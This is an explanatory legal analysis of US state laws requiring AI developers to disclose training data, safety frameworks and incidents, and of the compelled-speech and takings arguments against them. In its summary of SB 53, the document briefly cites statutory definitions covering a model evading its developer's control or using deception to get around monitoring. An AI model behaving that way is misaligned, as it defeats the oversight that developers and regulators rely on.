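# Constitutional limits on mandatory transparency for AI model developers

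## What must AI developers disclose, and on what constitutional grounds can they object?

Mandatory transparency laws require companies that build AI models to publish, or report to the government, facts about those models, such as what data a model learned from, which dangers the company tested for, and what has gone wrong since. In the United States, only states have passed such laws so far. California has two, one on the data behind generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and one on severe risks from the most powerful models. New York and Illinois have each enacted a law similar to the second.

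The largest developers already published some of this voluntarily. They have two main constitutional objections to being required to publish it. The first is that requiring a company to publish a statement compels it to speak, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. The second is that requiring a company to publish a secret may destroy valuable property, and under the Fifth Amendment the government must pay for private property it takes. The strength of either objection depends a good deal on the details of the law, such as whether it requires a yes-or-no answer on a website, an essay on catastrophic risk, or a confidential report to an emergency agency.

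### California's training-data law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, whether the system is free or paid. It has no size threshold, so a two-person startup that retrains someone else's model is covered if the retraining materially changes what the system does. State agencies are covered too. The disclosure duty took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must meet it again before each new release or substantial modification.

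The developer must post documentation on its own website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve items. The summary must identify the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data were collected and when the developer first used them. It must also state roughly how many data points the datasets contain, of what types, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. Finally, it must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether the developer cleaned or processed them and why, and whether it used synthetic data (artificial data generated from real examples). "Training" here includes testing and validating, so the duty extends to data that a developer used only to check its model.

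Developers can answer several of these items with a yes or no. They must give more detail about the sources of their datasets, but it is unclear how much. Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

Unlike all the later laws, AB 2013 also has no provision for redacting trade secrets and no penalty of its own. It would likely be enforced through California's general Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties for unlawful business practices. AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft, and national-security or defense systems available only to a federal entity. The Legislature re-enacted the core section in a 2025 cleanup bill, and the text in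 the AI legislation database AGORA, under *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, has the same twelve items.

### California's frontier safety law

Far fewer companies fall under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

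Its subject is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

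A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, its plan for assessing and reducing such risks. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would become dangerous, the measures the company takes when a model crosses one, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The company, rather than the state, chooses the thresholds and explains its approach. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

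That duty goes beyond disclosure because the company must also comply with whatever it has written. A developer that falls short of its published framework is liable for a penalty, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card or model card, the technical document that many developers already issue with a model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

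Two further duties run to the state government and not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. And any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four events count:

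- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

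Only the last can happen without any harm to people or property.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office will also issue a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

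California law allows developers to redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

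The redaction clause is generous, perhaps too generous for the law's purpose. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, warned shortly before SB 53 became law that developers might avoid accountability by invoking trade secrets. But the clause helps the state defend the law's constitutionality, because a company that may redact its trade secrets has trouble arguing that the law forces it to disclose them.

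### New York and Illinois

Amendments made New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act much like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's official index of the codified article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists an effective date of January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to comply yet.

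The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the same ten framework topics and the same redaction clause. It covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and spares accredited universities doing academic research. The differences matter more to a company's lawyers than to its engineers, but some of them bear on the constitutional question:

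- A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each framework topic. California's text has no such phrase.
- The deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, running from the point at which the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts enough for a reasonable belief that one has. Reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again in a suit by the Attorney General against a large developer.
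- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a share of the office's costs. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day.
- The office may adopt rules, and in doing so may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

The rulemaking power is the item to watch. A challenger can attack only the duties that exist, and New York's could grow.

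Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill modeled on the other two, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Like them, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and permits redactions in published documents. Unlike them, it requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted materials, and publish the auditor's report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The company must therefore publish someone else's judgment of its conduct, including any material departures from the act's requirements. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit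 duties start only in 2028. Penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, according to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, regards the three frontier laws as a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, counted the same three states. Other states may join them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes the state measures as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. Congress has not enacted an equivalent law.

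### Four kinds of duty, two kinds of audience

These laws require developers to disclose information about training data, safety plans and evaluations, or safety incidents. The main exception is New York's ownership statement, which resembles an ordinary business registration. None of the four statutes requires disclosure of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. A system prompt can contain anything from the date to directions on how to discuss politics. The closest requirement is to publish a model's intended uses and the general restrictions on them, which a company can do without revealing any of the prompt.

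| Subject | Published by the developer | Reported to the state in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Summary with twelve items (AB 2013) | Nothing |
| Safety plans and evaluations | Framework and transparency reports (SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois); redacted audit report (Illinois) | Summaries of risk assessments from internal use, normally every three months (SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois) |
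| Safety incidents | Nothing | Report within 15 days (SB 53) or 72 hours (RAISE Act, Illinois) |
| System prompts | Nothing | Nothing |

Publication and confidential reporting raise different constitutional problems. A company that must report an incident to an emergency office is still compelled to write something, but it doesn't have to address its customers. A trade secret can also survive a confidential report if the agency keeps it confidential, but it can't survive publication on a public website. This is one reason AB 2013, which has no redaction clause, is so exposed to trade-secret claims.

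### The constitutional grounds

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Since the 1920s, the Supreme Court has applied it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Freedom of speech includes the right not to speak. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the pledge. Companies also have a right not to speak.

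Yet companies must print ingredients on food and file accounts with securities regulators, and few people think the Constitution forbids these requirements. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of compelled speech, from strict scrutiny to the lenient *Zauderer* review of plain factual disclosures. Most disputes over AI transparency laws are about which test applies.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment provides that private property shall not be "taken for public use, without just compensation". It too binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, and has done so since 1897. Property here can include trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Because the clause allows takings if the government pays for them, the usual remedy is money afterwards rather than an order stopping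 the law. A developer that wants to keep its datasets secret rather than be paid for revealing them is therefore likely to rely on the First Amendment, under which courts readily issue such orders if the claim is strong.

Developers can also argue that a law is unconstitutionally vague because it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it requires or lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. They could make that argument about an undefined phrase such as "high-level summary." Preemption (a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state one) and the dormant Commerce Clause (states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it) are separate grounds that do not depend on speech or property rights.

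### What a court decides, and when

A developer can challenge a law as invalid in general (a facial challenge) or as invalid when enforced against that developer (an as-applied challenge). A successful facial challenge frees everyone from the law, but it is much harder to win. In free-speech cases, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two social-media cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of applications. Outside free speech, the challenger must usually meet an even higher standard and show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances.

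AB 2013 covers both a company with a carefully guarded collection of data and a small developer whose training data all come from a well-known public archive. The small developer gives away almost nothing in the required summary. A developer bringing a facial challenge must account for both cases. A developer bringing an as-applied challenge can limit its argument to its own datasets, but to win, it needs evidence of which dataset is secret, what a competitor would learn from the summary, and what steps it took to protect the data. It can ask the court to seal that evidence.

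The frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are also harder to strike down entirely because both have severability clauses, which keep the rest of the law in force if a court invalidates one part. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, for example, developers would still have to report incidents.

Most of these disputes reach a judge early, when the challenger requests a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case goes on. The challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor granting the order. The judge decides on a limited record, usually before the two sides have exchanged evidence and well before any trial.

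A ruling on a preliminary injunction does not finally decide whether a law is constitutional. A judge who refuses one may have found only that the company offered too little detail, and the company may win later with more. In the meantime, it has to comply. An appeal can still settle an important legal question, such as which First Amendment test applies, because a federal appeals court's rulings on points of law bind the trial courts in its region. For that reason, *xAI v. Bonta* is worth following. Elon Musk's company xAI is appealing the refusal of a preliminary injunction against AB 2013.

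### The federal government's part

The states also face opposition from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

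The order's wording is conditional. Trump did not declare any disclosure law unconstitutional, and the only state law he singled out was Colorado's, on discrimination by AI systems. The order does not reject disclosure requirements altogether, since it also instructs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. A federal standard would also have to comply with the First Amendment.

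The order also directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and called for states with laws on the Commerce Department's list to lose access to some federal broadband money. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in a lawsuit.

The Attorney General quickly announced the task force, in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Werner, 2026, *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws*). The Commerce Department's evaluation was due by March 11, but in late April Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still referred to it only as something the department had been due to publish. The communications commission's 90-day period begins only when that evaluation is published. In March the administration also issued a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's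 *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* mentions as part of the same campaign against state regulation.

The first court action concerned Colorado's AI law, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued to block it on April 9, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists the company's grounds as free speech (including compelled speech), the Commerce Clause, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month, which Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. But the department relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the state, and left the compelled-speech argument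 to xAI. Its intervention therefore shows little about how the government would argue against a law like AB 2013 or SB 53.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Blocking one in court requires the Commerce Department to refer the law, the Justice Department to sue, and a court to grant an injunction, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reminds companies that state statutes remain fully enforceable until a court grants an injunction or Congress passes a preemptive law.

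## How strictly do courts review a law that forces a company to disclose something?

The test a court chooses often determines the outcome of a First Amendment challenge to a disclosure law. The state usually loses under strict scrutiny and usually wins under *Zauderer* review. Intermediate scrutiny is the least predictable, because the result depends heavily on what evidence the state brings and how much the court demands.

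A court that follows the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, works through roughly these questions:

1. Does the law regulate speech at all? A law that regulates conduct, and affects speech only incidentally, may need to be no more than a rational way to address a problem. States can't count on this escape. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* cautions that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw and that the Supreme Court has not often upheld laws on this ground.
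2. Is the required speech commercial, meaning that it proposes a transaction or, on a broader reading, gives buyers information about a product on the market? If not, strict scrutiny applies.
3. If the speech is commercial, is the required statement purely factual, uncontroversial and about the company's own product or service? If so, the court applies *Zauderer* review. If not, it applies intermediate scrutiny.

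| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without burdening more speech than necessary | Depends on the evidence |
| *Zauderer* review | A reasonable connection to a real problem, and no undue burden | The law stands |

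The state bears the burden of proof under all three tests, even when a company asks for a preliminary injunction. In that case, the company can establish that it is likely to win by showing that the state will probably fail to justify the law.

### Why silence about facts has protection

Courts start with the hardest test even when a law only makes people state facts, mainly because of *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988). The case involved professional fundraisers, companies that charities pay to solicit donations. North Carolina required a fundraiser to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of its collections over the previous year had gone to charity. The figure was true, and many donors would have liked to know it.

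North Carolina argued that compelled facts are less of an imposition than compelled opinions. The Supreme Court disagreed, and gave the example of a law that makes anyone speaking in favor of a government project begin with the average cost overrun on similar projects. Such a law would change the speech by having the state write part of it, even though listeners might well find the overrun relevant. The Court therefore treated the fundraising rule as a regulation of the content of speech and struck it down.

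The Court also pointed out that North Carolina could inform donors without making fundraisers deliver the information. It could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, and it could prosecute fraud. An AI developer can cite this passage to argue that the state should do its own publishing. The state can answer that the Court saw nothing wrong with making fundraisers file the forms, which helps it defend duties to report to an agency, such as the incident reports under SB 53.

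In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court stated the principle more broadly than the case required. Massachusetts courts had ordered the private organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a group that wanted to march behind its own banner. The Court unanimously reversed because organizers shape a parade's message by choosing who marches in it. It also wrote that the right to stay silent covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid," and that business corporations have this right too. Companies often quote those lines, but *Riley* is the stronger precedent because *Hurley* involved neither a business nor a disputed fact. In the same passage, the Court said that states may require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising.

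### Central Hudson and the middle test

Advertising had no First Amendment protection to speak of until 1976, when the Supreme Court held that consumers have an interest in the free flow of commercial information. Four years later, *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980) set out how far states may restrict it. New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The Court reviewed the ban in four steps:

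1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails here, the state may ban it.
2. The state's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest.
4. The regulation must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York lost only at the last step. Saving energy was a substantial interest, and less advertising would presumably reduce demand, but the ban also kept utilities from advertising devices that save electricity. The Court regarded disclosure as milder than a ban, and one of the alternatives it suggested was to require advertisements to include information about the efficiency and cost of the service.

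Later decisions adjusted the last two steps. "Necessary" now means only that the law reasonably fits its purpose, so a state need not find the least restrictive law possible. But the Court has usually wanted evidence that a restriction works, and a state that offers only speculation can lose at the third step.

### What happened in Zauderer

The lenient test comes from a dispute over a newspaper advertisement. In 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 papers for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device, told readers not to assume it was too late to sue, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He gained 106 clients, but Ohio's disciplinary authorities charged him with breaking rules against illustrations and against soliciting clients through legal advice. They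 also charged that the advertisement was deceptive, because clients who lost would still owe court costs.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both commercial speech tests to a single advertisement. Ohio's rules on drawings and advice restricted what Zauderer could say, so the Court required the state to justify them under *Central Hudson*, and it failed. Ohio argued that pictures were undignified and could manipulate readers, but it had no evidence of this and had conceded that the drawing was accurate.

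Zauderer wanted the Court to apply the same test to the requirement that he include the missing statement about costs. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, replied that Zauderer had overlooked "material differences between disclosure requirements and outright prohibitions on speech." The requirement made him tell readers a little more but did not stop him from telling them anything.

White reasoned that commercial speech is protected mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact from them is "minimal." He also contrasted Ohio's rule with the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette*, since Ohio was prescribing the content of advertisements about legal fees, not beliefs about politics or religion. He concluded that advertisers have enough protection if the required disclosure is "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing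 deception of consumers." He added that unjustified or unduly burdensome requirements might still violate the First Amendment by discouraging companies from advertising.

A state therefore has to show much less than *Central Hudson* requires. Ohio did not need a survey to prove that readers confuse "fees" with "costs," because the danger was obvious. In a footnote, White wrote that a state need not choose the least restrictive means and may deal with one part of a problem at a time. He explained that a commercial speaker's right to withhold accurate information about his services is not fundamental enough to require strict scrutiny.

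The Court was less satisfied with Ohio's vague definition of the duty. It upheld a public reprimand but warned that disbarring a lawyer under such unclear rules would raise serious due process concerns. That warning supports the vagueness objection to AB 2013, at least where the penalty is heavy.

### How NIFLA limited the lenient test

States usually won under this doctrine until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018. California had required notices from clinics that mainly serve pregnant women. The bill's author had in mind the state's nearly 200 crisis pregnancy centers, largely Christian organizations that try to dissuade women from having abortions.

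Licensed clinics had to tell their clients that California offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and give them a telephone number. Unlicensed facilities had to say in a notice that the state had not licensed them and that no licensed medical provider supervised their services. They had to post this notice at the entrance and in a waiting area, in type of at least 48 points, and include it in all their advertising. In some counties both notices had to appear in 13 languages.

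The Ninth Circuit allowed both notices. It reviewed the licensed notice leniently, reasoning that professional speech has less protection than other speech. In a five-to-four decision, the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and found that the clinics would probably win their challenges to both notices.

Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, wrote that *Zauderer* did not apply to the licensed notice because its lenient test covers information about the speaker's own services, and the notice concerned the state's. Those services also included abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Without the *Zauderer* exception, the notice fell under the general rule that a law making people deliver a particular message regulates content and is presumptively unconstitutional.

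Thomas did not need to apply strict scrutiny, though, because the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. If California wanted low-income women to know about its programs, it made little sense to exempt most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics, which served more than 5.6 million patients a year. California could also have informed women itself, as the Court had suggested in *Riley*. The state replied that it had already tried advertising and that many eligible women still had not enrolled. It had no evidence for this, and Thomas added that, in any case, some of those women might not have wanted the services.

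The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to the unlicensed notice, and held that California would probably lose either way. The state had to prove that the notice requirement was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The legislature had said that women should know when they are getting care from licensed professionals. But at oral argument, California denied that it was justifying the law on the ground that women enter the centers without realizing what they are. The Court found the harm "purely hypothetical."

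The burden was clearer, because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement around those words, in as many as 13 languages. A center would probably have given up the billboard instead. The law also treated speakers inconsistently. It covered a facility that advertised pregnancy tests but exempted one across the street that advertised nonprescription contraceptives, although women were just as likely to think the second one was licensed.

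This test is stricter than White's. Thomas required disclosures to extend "no broader than reasonably necessary." The 1985 test also let a state address a problem piecemeal, whereas in 2018 the Court treated the narrow coverage of California's law as a sign that the state might be burdening speakers whose views it disliked. A challenger could make the same argument against SB 53, which places its heavier duties on a handful of large developers. The argument is weaker against SB 53 because the law selects those developers by computing power and revenue, which are poor proxies for a company's opinions. Four of the five justices in the *NIFLA* majority said, in a separate opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, that California appeared to have discriminated by viewpoint, and a state defending an ordinary product disclosure will stress how unusual that was.

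The ruling came at the preliminary stage, and the Court said California might gather better evidence later. It also did not decide whether a similar requirement would be lawful if it were better supported or less burdensome.

Justice Stephen Breyer worried in his dissent (reproduced on FindLaw) that the majority's reasoning could threaten other disclosure laws. He argued that virtually every such law makes someone deliver a particular message and so counts as content-based. His examples included securities filings and signs showing where the stairs are. The majority had tried to address this concern in one sentence, which left undisturbed any health and safety warnings that the law has long allowed, as well as "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products." Breyer thought such a general disclaimer would invite more litigation than it prevented.

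The first half of that sentence will do little to help AI transparency laws. It covers health and safety warnings that have long been considered permissible, and warnings about AI models are too new to qualify, even if they concern health or safety. The states have to rely on the second half, which covers factual disclosures and doesn't require that they be long accepted.

### Does Zauderer apply only to misleading advertising?

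White tied his test to preventing deception. He may have been describing the case in front of him, or he may have meant to limit the test to laws that prevent deception. This matters a great deal for AI developers, because AB 2013 and SB 53 apply whether or not a company has advertised anything.

xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) sets out the narrow reading of *Zauderer*. The company filed it in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug makers' challenge to an Oregon law on price disclosures. xAI argues that because a state may ban misleading advertising altogether, it may take the smaller step of making the advertiser correct it. On this argument, a company that has not advertised has misled nobody and has nothing to correct, so courts have no reason to review the law leniently. xAI adds that the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* outside the setting of misleading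 advertising.

Two later decisions give this reading some support. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Court upheld a federal rule requiring firms that advertise help with debt to disclose that they help people file for bankruptcy. It applied *Zauderer* and described the rule as a response to inherently misleading advertisements. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court struck down a program that made mushroom growers pay for generic mushroom advertising. The government could not rely on *Zauderer* because the payments were not needed to stop the growers' own advertisements from misleading anyone.

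Neither decision settles the matter. The government in *Milavetz* defended its rule only as a remedy for deception, so the Court had no reason to consider other purposes. The mushroom growers in *United Foods* had to fund persuasion, which is very different from having to state a fact about their own product.

The D.C. Circuit made the fullest argument for the broad reading in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), which it decided en banc, meaning with all its active judges rather than the usual three. A federal rule required meat labels to give the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat once labeled as a product of the United States and Canada might now need a label stating that the animal was born in Canada but raised and slaughtered in the United States. Meat industry trade associations objected, partly because the rule made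 it costly to process animals from different countries together. The government did not defend the rule as a way to prevent deception.

The court upheld the rule under *Zauderer* and overruled its own earlier decisions to the extent that they had limited the test to disclosures meant to prevent deception. Judge Stephen Williams conceded that White's statement of the test could be read either way, but White's reasons were broader. White considered a seller's interest in withholding a plain fact minimal because buyers benefit from facts, and that reason applies equally when the state wants buyers informed for some other purpose.

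Williams also explained why the state needs so little evidence. Under *Central Hudson*, a state must show that its regulation will achieve its purpose, and a reasonable disclosure requirement achieves the purpose of informing buyers about a product almost by definition. The court still had to decide whether informing them was an adequate purpose, and it considered more than consumer curiosity. Congress had required country-of-origin marks on various goods since 1890, shoppers had shown interest in such labels on food, and the labels could limit the damage from an outbreak of food-borne illness. The court found these interests substantial together, so it did not decide whether a lesser interest would be enough.

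Two of the eleven judges dissented, and Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, agreed only with the result. He reviewed the labels under *Central Hudson*. In his view, a government cannot justify a disclosure just by saying that it wants consumers to have the information, because that would be true of every disclosure law. Some customers would like to know whether a doctor has ever performed an abortion, or which party a shop's owners support, but he did not think a state could compel answers for that reason. He accepted traditional aims such as preventing deception and protecting health and safety, and he upheld the meat labels because the government has a historical interest in supporting American farmers and manufacturers.

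xAI quotes this opinion repeatedly, with good reason. It is the most useful indication of how one current justice might approach a law like AB 2013, and a summary of training data has no history going back to 1890. But Kavanaugh applied intermediate scrutiny to a compelled disclosure, which is not what xAI wants. The company argues that *Central Hudson* governs only restrictions on commercial speech. On that view, a required disclosure that falls outside *Zauderer* goes straight to strict scrutiny, with nothing in between.

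That is the most ambitious part of xAI's argument and, on the existing cases, the weakest. It is hard to reconcile with White's footnote, in which he declined to treat a commercial speaker's silence as a fundamental right. It also fits poorly with *NIFLA*, where the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a compelled notice, although only to show that the notice would fail even that test.

Most of the appeals courts that have considered whether *Zauderer* applies beyond preventing deception favor the states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in xAI's appeal over AB 2013, lists rulings from the Second, Fifth, Ninth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits that apply it more broadly. The Supreme Court sent two of the five back on other grounds in *Moody v. NetChoice*, so they carry less weight. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley*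 (2019), on a notice that cellphone shops had to give their customers, matters most for AB 2013 because it binds the panel that hears xAI's appeal.

Supreme Court opinions offer suggestive evidence for the broad reading. In *Moody*, a case about a different issue, the justices cited *Zauderer* in passing when explaining how to review disclosure duties for social media companies, and did not question its use there. The *NIFLA* sentence on "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products" is better evidence because it does not mention deception. xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may also come under *Zauderer* because of their long history, but the footnote leaves out the rest of the *NIFLA* sentence.

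Two free-speech decisions from 2025 did not resolve the issue. The Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of a social media app in *TikTok v. Garland* and age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. It applied intermediate scrutiny in both cases, but neither ruling was about *Zauderer*. In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology still relied on appeals-court precedent and noted that the drug makers' dispute was before the Supreme Court. For now, a developer in California faces the broad reading and would need the Supreme Court to change it.

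### One number under three tests

AB 2013 requires developers to post twelve items on their websites, including roughly how many data points they used to train each model. Suppose a developer has never mentioned the size of its datasets in its advertising and does not want to disclose it.

Under strict scrutiny, the state would probably lose. It would need a compelling interest, and helping customers compare products is unlikely to count as one. In *Riley*, the Court gave little weight even to a state's interest in telling donors where their money goes. The state would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as a voluntary labeling scheme or a public information campaign on how companies train models, would not be enough.

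The case would be closer under intermediate scrutiny. Courts may well accept that the state has a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what developers and customers know. The state would find it harder to show that disclosing the number of data points helps. A data point might be a sentence, an image or an entire book, so two developers could post figures that a buyer cannot compare, and a larger number doesn't reliably mean a better model. The state would want evidence that buyers, or the researchers and journalists who advise them, can use the figure. It could more easily show that the law is narrow enough, because the law requires only a rough count and leaves the data themselves private.

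*Zauderer* review would favor the state because a count is factual, concerns the company's own product, and is not politically controversial. One line on a website would not drown out the company's own message, as the required notice on the "Choose Life" billboard would have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that developers write these disclosures themselves and may add any explanation they like, so a company that considers the bare number misleading can say why. The state would still have to show that the disclosure addresses a real problem, because a hypothetical one is not enough under *NIFLA*.

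The developer might object that disclosing the number would help its rivals. That objection is serious, but it fits better in a claim that the state has taken a trade secret, because burdens matter under this test when they discourage companies from speaking.

On the narrow reading of *Zauderer*, the state could not use the lenient test here, because the developer has made no advertising claim that the number would correct. The result could change if the developer advertised that it had trained its model on twice as much data as any competitor. If the state could show that this claim was likely to mislead customers without the actual figure, even xAI's reading would let the state require the developer to disclose the figure.

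## Does a required report about a product count as commercial speech?

A company that challenges a disclosure law often argues first that the required statement is not commercial speech. If the court agrees, it will probably apply strict scrutiny, and the state will probably lose. When drug makers challenged an Oregon law that required reports explaining price increases, Oregon did not claim that the law could survive strict scrutiny. It had to persuade the judges that the reports were commercial speech or that strict scrutiny did not apply for some other reason.

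Oregon won on appeal, 2–1, in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Andrew R. Stolfi* (*PhRMA v. Stolfi*, 2025). The ruling binds federal trial courts in California, so it matters to AI companies even though it is about medicines.

### A definition made for advertisements

The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction." A poster that gives the price of a bag of flour easily fits this definition. A brochure that both promotes a product and informs the reader is harder to classify. The Court considered such material in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983). A federal law banned the mailing of unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. Youngs sold contraceptives and wanted to mail pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning.

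The Court considered three factors:

- whether the speech is an advertisement;
- whether it refers to a particular product;
- whether the speaker has an economic motive for it.

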